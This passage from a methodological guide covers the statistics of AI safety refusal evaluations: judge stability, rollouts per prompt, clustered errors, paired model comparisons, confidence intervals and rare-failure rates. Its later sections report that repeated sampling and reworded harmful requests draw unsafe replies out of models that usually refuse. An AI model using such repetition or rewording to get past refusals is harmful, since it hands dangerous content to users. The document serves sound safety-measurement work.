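Setting the tested model's temperature to zero does not change the judge's temperature. Tamba graded the same items 20 times with aisev, the Japanese tool that left its judge at the default temperature, and the verdicts on the least stable items disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduced the problem but did not remove it. One or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even when Tamba restricted the judge to its most likely token. Clear-cut items are probably much more stable. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) ran judges five times at temperature zero on answers to a general-knowledge test and found their verdicts consistent.

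A few unstable items can still move a refusal rate. If a judge is equally likely to label each of 7 replies in a set of 100 either way, the measured rate will have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points between runs, even if the replies never change.

Miller's objection to greedy decoding applies less to the judge, because the tested model's randomness is part of what users experience, while the judge's is only measurement error. A low judge temperature is therefore sensible where the provider allows it, but it makes some errors more consistent. A judge that mislabels a certain kind of partial answer 60% of the time when sampling may mislabel it every time at temperature zero. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels, argues that the usual checks of judges overlook how much attacks and differences between models alter the text to be judged.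 A consistent judge still needs checking against human labels on the kind of replies it will grade.

### Models without a temperature setting

Evaluators can no longer choose greedy decoding for some of the most widely used models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature, top_p and top_k sampling settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5.

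OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores these settings. Amazon's Bedrock service returned an error, "temperature is deprecated for this model", according to a user's bug report, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. The error is safer for an evaluator, because if a service silently drops the setting, a team may report that it used greedy decoding when the model was sampling.

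OpenAI has similar limits. One GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message a user quotes in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Some later GPT-5 models accept other values, but only with reasoning turned off.

The restriction also affects judges and safety filters. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for screening a chatbot's inputs and outputs, set the temperature to 0.001 when it used a language model for these checks, but OpenAI's reasoning models rejected that setting. *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* (Pouyanpi, 2025) solved this by leaving the setting out for those models, so the checks run at the default of 1.

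Newer models have other settings that an evaluator needs to record. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users can control the depth of the model's reasoning, through a setting called effort, but cannot turn reasoning off. The default effort is medium, whereas for Claude Opus 5 it was high. An evaluator who compares the two models without setting effort therefore changes both the model and the effort level.

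### When to use greedy decoding

Greedy decoding is well suited to regression tests, which check whether a change to a system has altered its behaviour. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty compressed models, repeated part of its tests on a second machine with the same type of graphics processor, the same software and the same task order. All 225 answers were byte-for-byte identical. When the baseline is that stable, any new difference points to the developer's change. Kadadekar likewise used greedy decoding to separate the effect of batching from sampling noise.

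The developer should check that the baseline is stable. Rane compared three restarts of one unchanged setup and found that each pair differed on between 25 and 62 of 3,380 grades. A test based on a single pair wrongly flagged one of the three restarts as a change. Rane recommends batch-invariant kernels or, failing that, at least three baseline runs, some with the requests in a different order.

Comparing individual prompts as well as the average can reveal changes that the average hides. When Rane stored some of the model's intermediate results at lower precision, 3.36% of the grades changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.13 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled.

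Even a stable greedy test can miss a large change. Suppose an update lowers the refusal probability of every prompt from 0.95 to 0.55. If greedy decoding picks the more likely outcome, the measured refusal rate will be 100% both before and after. If the next update lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.45, the measured rate will drop to zero. Sampling would show a fall of 40 percentage points, then one of 10.

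Greedy decoding is also the right choice for evaluating a product that uses it, provided the evaluator tests on the same engine and under a similar load. If a chatbot samples its replies, users never encounter greedy decoding, so estimating how often they will be refused requires rollouts at the settings the product uses.

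## How many rollouts per prompt are worth paying for?

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more prompts and more rollouts per prompt. A budget of 4,000 rollouts could cover 4,000 prompts once or 400 prompts ten times. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to choose numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against cost. The right balance depends on how much of the error comes from the choice of prompts and how much from the rollouts.

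### The variance of a refusal rate

Let V be the prompt variance and S the average sampling variance. For each prompt, the model refuses some fraction of K rollouts. That fraction differs from the prompt's refusal probability p by a random error with variance p(1 − p)/K, because averaging K independent labels divides their variance by K. The values of p also differ between prompts, with variance V. The fraction for a randomly chosen prompt therefore has variance V + S/K, and the average over n independently chosen prompts has variance

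(V + S/K) / n.

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding rollouts shrinks only the second. For the pool of five kinds of prompt described earlier, running five random prompts once each gives a standard error of √(0.218/5), or 21 percentage points. Unlimited rollouts of those five prompts would lower it only to 17.

If only the n prompts on the list matter, V drops out and the variance is S/(nK). If a team saves money by running a random n of its own N prompts but wants the rate over all N, the variance is V(1 − n/N)/n + S/(nK), which equals the fixed-list formula when n = N. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested formulas of this kind on real benchmark results and found that leaving out the correction for a finite pool gave errors of 13% to 35% in the predicted spread.

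Miller recommends choosing K so that S/K is much smaller than V, since further rollouts then make little difference. In Miller's example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes S twice V. Using two rollouts per prompt instead of one then cuts the variance by a third, and no number of rollouts can cut it by more than two thirds.

### Refusal probabilities near 0 and 1

Few refusal sets have probabilities spread that evenly. Most prompts in them have a p close to 0 or 1, which leaves less sampling variance for extra rollouts to remove. The Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe this pattern. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean m is a/(a + b). When a + b is large, the values bunch around the mean, and when it is small, they pile up at the two ends. The two variances are

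V = m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1)

S = m(1 − m)(a + b) / (a + b + 1).

Dividing S by V gives a + b. The even spread in Miller's example is a Beta distribution with a = b = 1, so its ratio is 2. In tests of ability, Wang found that a ratio of 1 fitted the data well and that the ratio tended to be lower for more accurate models. Wang had no refusal data, but the ratio is probably lower still for plainly harmful requests, which models refuse almost every time.

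Take a set with a mean refusal rate of 90% and a + b = 0.25. Only about 8% of the prompts then have a p between 10% and 90%. The expected flip rate over twenty rollouts is about 12%, which is close to what Larsen found with yes-or-no labels (11% or 18%, depending on how partial answers count). V is 0.072 and S is 0.018. With 400 prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Rollouts per prompt | Rate across similar prompts | Rate on these 400 prompts |
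|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.21 |
| No limit | 1.34 | 0 |

Running ten times as many rollouts per prompt lowers the standard error by less than a tenth if the claim is about similar prompts in general, but by more than two thirds if it is only about the 400 prompts themselves.

You can't tell the ratio from the average refusal rate. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. The reverse was true on questions about whether an argument is valid, so extra runs would help more on that task.

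A small trial with two rollouts per prompt is enough to estimate the ratio. Half the share of prompts whose two labels disagree estimates S, and m(1 − m) − S estimates V. In the example, about 14 of the 400 prompts (3.6%) would get one refusal and one answer, which gives the correct S of 0.018. With so few disagreements, the estimate could easily be off by a quarter, but it would still be accurate enough to choose between one rollout and ten.

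### Why the rollouts cannot be pooled

The correct standard error is 1.36 points for similar prompts in general and 0.21 points for the fixed list. Treating the 4,000 labels as independent observations gives √(0.9 × 0.1 / 4,000), or 0.47 points, which is wrong for both estimands. That figure is too small for similar prompts in general, because ten rollouts of one prompt mostly repeat the same information, and too large for the fixed list, because the pooled formula counts the fixed differences between prompts as random error.

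Clustered standard errors correct the first mistake. A cluster is a group of observations that may be correlated, in this case the rollouts of one prompt. The evaluator subtracts the overall refusal rate from each label (1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer), adds up the results within each cluster and squares each cluster's total. To get the standard error, the evaluator adds up these squares, takes the square root and then divides by the total number of labels. When every prompt has the same K, the evaluator can get almost the same standard error more simply by averaging each prompt's labels and treating the n averages as the data.

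The ratio of the correct variance to the pooled one is what survey statisticians call the design effect. For clusters of K labels, it is 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same cluster. For rollouts of one prompt, ρ equals V/(V + S), or 0.8 in the example. This gives a design effect of 8.2, so the 4,000 rollouts carry as much information about similar prompts as 488 prompts run once each.

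For the fixed list, the evaluator needs the variation within each prompt. If f is the fraction of a prompt's K rollouts that were refusals, f(1 − f)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that prompt's error variance. Averaging these values over the n prompts and dividing by n gives the squared standard error. A common alternative is to run the whole set K times and take the standard deviation of the K overall rates, but this discards the per-prompt results. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each, every answer being a fair coin flip, and the variance of the alternative estimate was about 500 times that of the within-prompt estimate. The within-prompt formula assumes independent errors on different prompts, so it omits the extra variation from reusing one seed for a whole run.

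Prompts can form clusters too. Safety sets often contain rewordings or translations of one request, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The clustered error was 1.62 points and the ordinary one 0.86. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. In *evalci*, a description of a Python library for comparing evaluation results, Chandrahas (2026) attributes that threefold gap to repeated sampling of the same item, but the gap came from questions that shared a passage.

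Qiu measured how much clustering can cost. The test material was a set of school mathematics problems built from templates, in which each template produces many versions with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems for a small open model and recorded how much its score varied between draws:

| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points |
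| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points |

The template explained about three quarters of the variation in the model's success rate across problems, so extra versions of a template added little. For coding tasks, the software project explained a median of only 3.4%. The share for rewordings of a harmful request could be anywhere in between, and an evaluator would have to measure it.

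A team that uses a language model to turn 400 requests into 4,000 prompts can easily overlook how much less precise its estimate is than one from 4,000 unrelated prompts. If rewording a request left p unchanged, ten versions of it would reduce the standard error exactly as much as ten rollouts of the original. If the original request explained 74% of the prompt variance, as templates did in Qiu's pilot data, the standard error in the running example would be 1.2 points with the reworded prompts, compared with 1.4 for ten rollouts of each original request and 0.5 for 4,000 unrelated prompts.

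Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu tested a related method, the cluster bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling whole clusters from the data. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time when 40 coding tasks came from two projects. Ordinary intervals did better when Qiu multiplied their width by the square root of a design effect estimated from separate pilot data. On the mathematics problems, these widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A team that has tested earlier models on the same prompts already has such pilot data.

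### Comparing two models

An evaluator often wants to know whether one model refuses more than another, or whether an update changed the refusal rate. If each model gets different prompts, the variance of the difference in refusal rates is the sum of the variances of the two estimated rates. A paired comparison runs both models on the same prompts and analyses the difference on each one. If the models tend to refuse the same prompts, much of the prompt variance cancels out.

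Miller writes the prompt variance that remains as

ω² = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B),

where p_A and p_B are the refusal probabilities of models A and B on the same prompt. If σ_A² and σ_B² are their average sampling variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of rollouts per prompt, the variance of the measured difference is

(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n.

The minimum detectable effect, δ, is the smallest true difference that a test will detect with a stated probability. At the usual 5% significance level, a measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away. That gives

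δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n),

and solving for n gives the number of prompts needed to detect a chosen difference:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6, and ω² is 1/9. Raising K from 1 to 10 for both models cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The value of ω² is an error, because Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes ω² equal to 1/12. A value of 1/9 would fit a correlation of 1/3. With 1/12, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The same error affects Miller's estimate of how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of 3 points when there is no sampling variance, which should be 727 instead of 969.

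For refusals, suppose both models have the distribution of p in the running example and their refusal probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two versions of one model. Then ω² is 2 × 0.072 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0144, and the two sampling variances add up to 0.036. Pairing has removed 90% of the prompt variance and none of the sampling variance, so sampling is now the larger source of error. The minimum detectable differences, in percentage points, are:

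| Design | Rollouts per model | Across similar prompts | On these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, K = 1 | 400 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 400 prompts, K = 2 | 800 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 400 prompts, K = 5 | 2,000 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 400 prompts, K = 10 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 4,000 prompts, K = 1 | 4,000 | 1.0 | – |

Without pairing, the smallest difference detectable with 400 prompts per model is 5.9 points with one rollout per prompt and 5.4 with ten. Pairing therefore lowers the detectable difference more than adding rollouts does here, and it takes no extra work if the evaluator already planned to use the same prompts for each model.

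Extra rollouts per prompt help less when the two models' refusal probabilities are less correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the detectable difference falls from 4.6 points at K = 1 to 3.9 at K = 10, while running 4,000 prompts once each would reduce it to 1.5. Estimating the correlation from single labels would give too low a value, because labels contain sampling noise. If the true correlation were 0.9, the correlation between labels would be only about 0.72.

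Wang measured these quantities on tests of ability for many pairs of models and found that sampling variance was usually larger than prompt variance in paired comparisons. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from sampling. On HumanEval, pairing and repeated runs together reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

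The variance of the differences between two models' measured fractions on each prompt overestimates ω², because those differences include sampling noise. The excess is (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K, so it is larger when K is small. In the running example with K = 5, the variance would be 0.0216 instead of 0.0144. The evaluator has to subtract an estimate of this excess, however many prompts they collect. Without this correction, Wang's estimates for one mathematics test had a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 questions.

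With one rollout per prompt, the comparison reduces to counting the prompts on which the two versions disagree. The running example would have about 20 such prompts among its 400. Suppose the old version alone refused 15 and the new version alone refused 5. The refusal rate has then fallen by 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 4% of the time, so the fall is just significant at the 5% level. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Chandrahas's library includes.

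Ranking many models raises the risk of false positives. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were identical, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce 1.8 significant differences on average. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on a test of 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. Refusal sets usually have a few hundred prompts, so small gaps between adjacent models in a refusal-rate ranking are even less reliable.

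### Dividing the budget

If new prompts add no cost beyond their rollouts, an evaluator who wants to generalize to similar prompts should run each prompt once and spend the rest of the budget on new ones. This also applies to paired comparisons, as the last row of the table above shows. Extra rollouts are worth running when the list of prompts is fixed, or when good new prompts are scarce or expensive. They help most when the comparison is paired, because pairing leaves less prompt variance.

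*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls on new questions first and then on new wordings.

Prompts are rarely free, because someone has to write them, check them and decide whether a model ought to refuse them. If a new prompt costs c and a rollout, including the judge's work, costs r, the best number of rollouts per prompt for a single model is

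K = √((c/r) × (S/V)).

If a new prompt costs as much as 100 rollouts, the best K in the running example is √(100 × 0.25) = 5. For the same total spending, five rollouts per prompt give a standard error only about 7% lower than one rollout does. In the paired comparison, the best K is about 11, which lowers the standard error by 35%, but five rollouts already lower it by 32%.

With one rollout per prompt on a fixed list, the evaluator also cannot show that the estimate is accurate, even if it is, because a single label gives no information about how often a second label for the same prompt would differ. The safe choice is to assume the largest sampling variance that the overall rate allows, m(1 − m). In the running example, this gives a standard error of 1.50 points, while the true one is 0.67.

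Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, show that repeating only some of the prompts largely solves this problem. They used recorded results for 880 coding tasks with five runs each, and supposed that an evaluator could use only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then uses the number of disagreements between the two runs to limit how far the estimate can be from the full average. Its 95% intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly drawn runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The method works best when disagreements are rare, as they are in most refusal sets.

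An evaluator can also decide when to stop while the test is running. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute describes software that stops sampling once the estimate is precise enough. In a test with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in nine settings and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores near the top or bottom of the scale needed the fewest runs. The software is deliberately slower to stop when the measured rate is below 1%, but it takes no such precaution near 100%. An evaluator who uses it on harmful requests should therefore score compliance as 1 and refusal as 0, so that rare cases of compliance trigger the extra sampling. (Stopping early on some prompts and continuing with others raises separate problems, which belong to the discussion of variable prompts.)

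Neither extra rollouts nor extra prompts remove a judge's systematic errors. Messing had three judge models rate the safety of 141 replies. The choice of judge contributed 44% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular replies contributed another 17%. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge about the same reply contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three versions of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five versions and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

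These percentages are rough, because the 141 replies came from 36 prompts and three judges are too few to measure precisely how much judges differ. But if the choice of judge moves a refusal rate by a standard deviation of one point, the standard error with a single judge can't fall below one point, even with a million prompts. Once an evaluation is large enough, adding a second judge or a sample of human labels helps more than adding rollouts.

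### Intervals near 0% and 100%

Most evaluators turn a standard error into a 95% confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions and true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

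The method does much worse when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%, as many are. If a model refuses all 100 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. A model with a true refusal rate of 99% gets that result 37% of the time, so its 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. With 98 refusals out of 100, the interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%.

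Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate from which the measured rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the true rate would imply. For a measured rate f from n prompts, with z = 1.96, its ends are

(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The other option is a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with a prior distribution, a statement of how likely each rate was before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, r refusals out of n give a Beta distribution with a = 1 + r and b = 1 + n − r, and its middle 95% is the interval. The alternatives give similar results for 100 prompts:

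| Refusals out of 100 | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 99.97% |

A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

These formulas assume one rollout per prompt and unrelated prompts. With several rollouts, the evaluator can replace n in the Wilson formula with the equivalent number of single-rollout prompts, which is 488 for the 400 prompts with ten rollouts each. A measured rate of 90% then gives an interval from 87.0% to 92.4%. If every rollout was a refusal, the evaluator can't estimate the design effect from the data, and the cautious choice is to set n to the number of prompts rather than rollouts.

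A hierarchical model estimates the refusal rate and the differences between prompts together. Bowyer and colleagues tested one in which each cluster has its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. If each prompt is a cluster of rollouts, this is the model in the running example, except that it estimates a + b from the data. Of the methods they tried, only the hierarchical model gave the right coverage for clustered questions at every sample size. Clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow with little data.

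In *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a more general version with levels for repeated runs, items, topics and models. It uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it furthest for the groups with the least data. They recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Larsen's set, for instance, has only 15 requests about self-harm, which are too few to give a precise refusal rate on their own. Partial pooling would also use data from the other categories to estimate that rate.

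This assumes that the categories resemble one another. If a model treats a small category quite differently from the rest, as Larsen's models treated copyright requests, the estimate for that category will be too close to the average. When NIST tested similar statistical models on 22 language models, the intervals were narrower in many cases, but the method required more assumptions about the data. The evalstats package, which is built for statistics on small evaluations, uses conventional methods, although its designers agree in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) that Bayesian methods are more principled for small samples.

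## What if the concern is a rare failure?

For harmful requests, a failure is a rollout in which the model does not refuse. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p, it fails on that prompt with probability q = 1 − p. An evaluator can use the same labels to estimate four different failure rates.

The average failure rate is the mean over prompts of q, the model's probability of failing on a given prompt. The majority failure rate is the share of prompts on which the model fails in more than half of its rollouts. The at-least-once rate is the share on which it fails at least once in k tries, which happens on a given prompt with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. The all-k rate is the share on which it fails in all k tries, which happens with probability q^k. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use an all-k rule, counting a prompt as a success for the attacker only if all k evaluations return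 a harmful verdict.

In the previous section's running example, the average refusal rate was 90% and most prompts had a p near 0 or 1. The expected failure rates for such a set are:

| Tries per prompt | Average | Majority | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 25% | 2% |

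More rollouts make the estimated average more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it. They do raise the at-least-once rate, towards the share of prompts that can fail, and lower the all-k rate, towards the share that always fail. Like a flip rate, these two rates are hard to interpret without the number of rollouts.

An evaluator should therefore fix k in advance and draw at least k rollouts per prompt. If a prompt fails in c of K rollouts, the unbiased estimate of its chance of failing at least once in k tries is 1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k), where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from K. The unbiased estimate of the all-k rate is C(c, k)/C(K, k). Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, warn against substituting the observed fraction c/K for q in the formulas, which makes at-least-once rates too low and all-k rates too high. For a prompt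 that fails in 2 of 10 rollouts, this substitution gives a 67% chance of at least one failure in five tries, while the unbiased estimate is 78%.

If k is larger than K, the evaluator has to extrapolate. Tironi and colleagues do this by fitting a mixture of Beta distributions to the results. On mathematics and science tests, they used five tries per task to predict all-k and at-least-once results for up to 60 tries. The average error was 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the test, compared with 13 to 15 for the shortcut. Refusals may be harder to extrapolate. Five tries without a failure barely help distinguish a q of 0 from a q of 0.1%, a difference that matters greatly over 1,000 tries.

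### Two models with the same average

Suppose model X fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model Y always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

| Failure rate | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 1% |
| Majority | 0% | 1% |
| At least once in 100 tries | 63% | 1% |
| In all 100 tries | almost 0% | 1% |

An evaluator who draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs each once should expect about 10 failures from either model. The count also varies between draws in the same way for both, so the evaluator cannot tell X from Y with one rollout per prompt. Rerunning ten of the failed prompts once each would probably be enough to tell them apart, because Y will fail on all ten again, while X has a 90% chance of refusing all ten.

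The two models need different remedies. Y's developer can look for what the failing prompts have in common and train the model on similar ones. X has no particular weak spot, and anyone who sends it the same harmful request 100 times will probably get an answer.

Real models fall between two extremes, one where every prompt has the same failure probability and one where each prompt either always or never fails. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts five times each and, in a separate run, 150 times each. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe replies 7.50% of the time in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. At the first extreme, with a failure probability of 7.5%, practically all 5,694 prompts would have failed at least once in 150 tries. At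 the second, the count would have been about 430 in both runs.

As this example shows, putting the average failure rate into 1 − (1 − q)^k can greatly overstate the at-least-once rate. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same point about repeated attempts at test questions. The formula flattens out as q rises, so prompts with high failure rates account for much of the average but add little to the at-least-once rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that how fast the at-least-once rate rises in the long run depends on how many prompts have a failure probability close to zero. The running example has many such prompts, so ten times as many tries reduces the share of prompts without a failure by only about 6%.

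With enough tries, the at-least-once rate can become very high. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests at a temperature of 1.0. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. With few samples per request, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

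These figures are very sensitive to errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 at random, 63% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 tries. The judge was probably more accurate than that, at least for Olmo 3 7B, since only 17.9% of requests drew a flagged reply from that model. Even so, an evaluator who reports an at-least-once rate from thousands of rollouts should have people read the flagged replies, which are few when failures are rare.

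### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) measures a model's failures when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Keita Broadwater introduced it in February 2026 in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapting the engineering practice of stressing electronic parts so that faults appear sooner. Broadwater ran 90 prompts from the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety set, five from each of 18 risk categories, on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each prompt got 100 rollouts at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The method treats rollouts of one prompt at one temperature as independent trials with the same failure probability, so it models the number of failures as binomial.

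For comparison, Broadwater ran a conventional test with three rollouts per prompt at temperature 0. A safe reply scored 1, an evasive one 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one 0. GPT-OSS and Gemma scored about the same, at 0.989 and 0.978. But with 100 rollouts per prompt at the same temperature, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%.

The extra rollouts cannot be the main reason for this gap, because the average failure rate does not depend on the number of rollouts. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since the short test deducted half a point for an evasive reply and the long one counted it as a full failure. But applying the short test's scoring to the labels from the 100 rollouts still gives only about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, both far below the scores from three rollouts. Random error in the short test should be under 2 points, so the two tests probably differed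 in some other way too, perhaps in how they combined the labels for each prompt.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent replies (6.1% of all its replies), while most of Gemma's were evasive ones (14.1%). Gemma's failure rate was 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS when counting harmful, evasive and incoherent replies, 4.3 times when counting only harmful replies, and 11.4 times when counting harmful and evasive replies.

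Broadwater describes independence as a practical approximation, because shared server conditions could make replies to the same prompt resemble one another. This is a particular concern at temperature 0, where 100 rollouts mostly repeat one reply. An evaluator can test for independence by running the rollouts in batches on different days. If a prompt's failure rate varies between batches of K rollouts by much more than √(q(1 − q)/K), the rollouts are not independent. Broadwater and Broadwater's two runs, at temperature 0.2, pass a rough version of this test. The average rate hardly changed between them, and 764 of the 771 prompts on which Qwen failed in the short run also failed in the long one.

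Rollouts pooled across prompts are not independent. The companion paper *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports an average failure rate of 14.4% for four models with three rollouts per prompt. If all the prompts and models had shared that failure probability, 63% of the prompt-model pairs would have had no failures. Allowing for differences between the models raises this to about 65%, but the observed share was 81.7%, so the failures must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts.

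The companion paper also concludes that tests with few rollouts underestimate the failure rate. This is true of the at-least-once rate but not of the average rate, which stayed at 7.5% in the later study.

### When there are no failures

Suppose a model refuses in all of N independent trials. If its failure probability were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^N, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 refusals, the bound is about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/N.

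Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* stresses that this does not show that a treatment is safe, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In a refusal test, the equivalent question is how many failures the judge misses. The judge in Broadwater and Broadwater's study caught 76% of the failures that a human found in a sample of 200 replies. At that detection rate, the bound rises from 3/N to about 3.9/N.

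Now suppose a model refuses each of 300 prompts ten times. It is tempting to set N to 3,000 and report a bound of 0.1%, but the right bound depends on the claim:

| Claim | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Average over these 300 prompts | 0.1% |
| Average over similar new prompts | 1% |
| One particular prompt | 26% |

The 0.1% bound holds for the fixed list even if q differs between prompts, provided the rollouts are independent. It doesn't hold for new prompts. Suppose model Y always fails on 1% of prompts and refuses the rest. A random set of 300 prompts has a 5% chance of including none that Y fails on, and Y will then refuse every time, however many times the evaluator runs each prompt. Only new prompts can reveal the problem, so N has to be the number of prompts if the bound is to cover new ones.

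For a single prompt, only its own ten rollouts count. If none of them fails, the exact 95% upper bound on that prompt's failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. The 3/N approximation is poor when N is this small.

### Choosing an estimand

The average failure rate is usually the best choice for comparing models because the paired methods in the previous section apply to it directly. An at-least-once comparison requires the same k for both models, and a different k can reverse the ranking, as it did for Llama and Qwen.

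A release threshold for dangerous information should normally use the at-least-once rate, because one answer may be enough to cause harm. A sensible k is the number of tries a determined user could make before the developer blocked the account. For example, for a prompt to have at most a 1% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries, its failure rate per try, q, has to be about 0.01% or lower. Showing this for a single prompt takes about 30,000 tries, all refused.

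A determined user would also try different wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure probability rose from about one in ten million with the original wording to 28% with the most harmful rewording. Thousands of rollouts of the original wording would almost certainly have shown no failures, so a release test needs many wordings as well as many tries.

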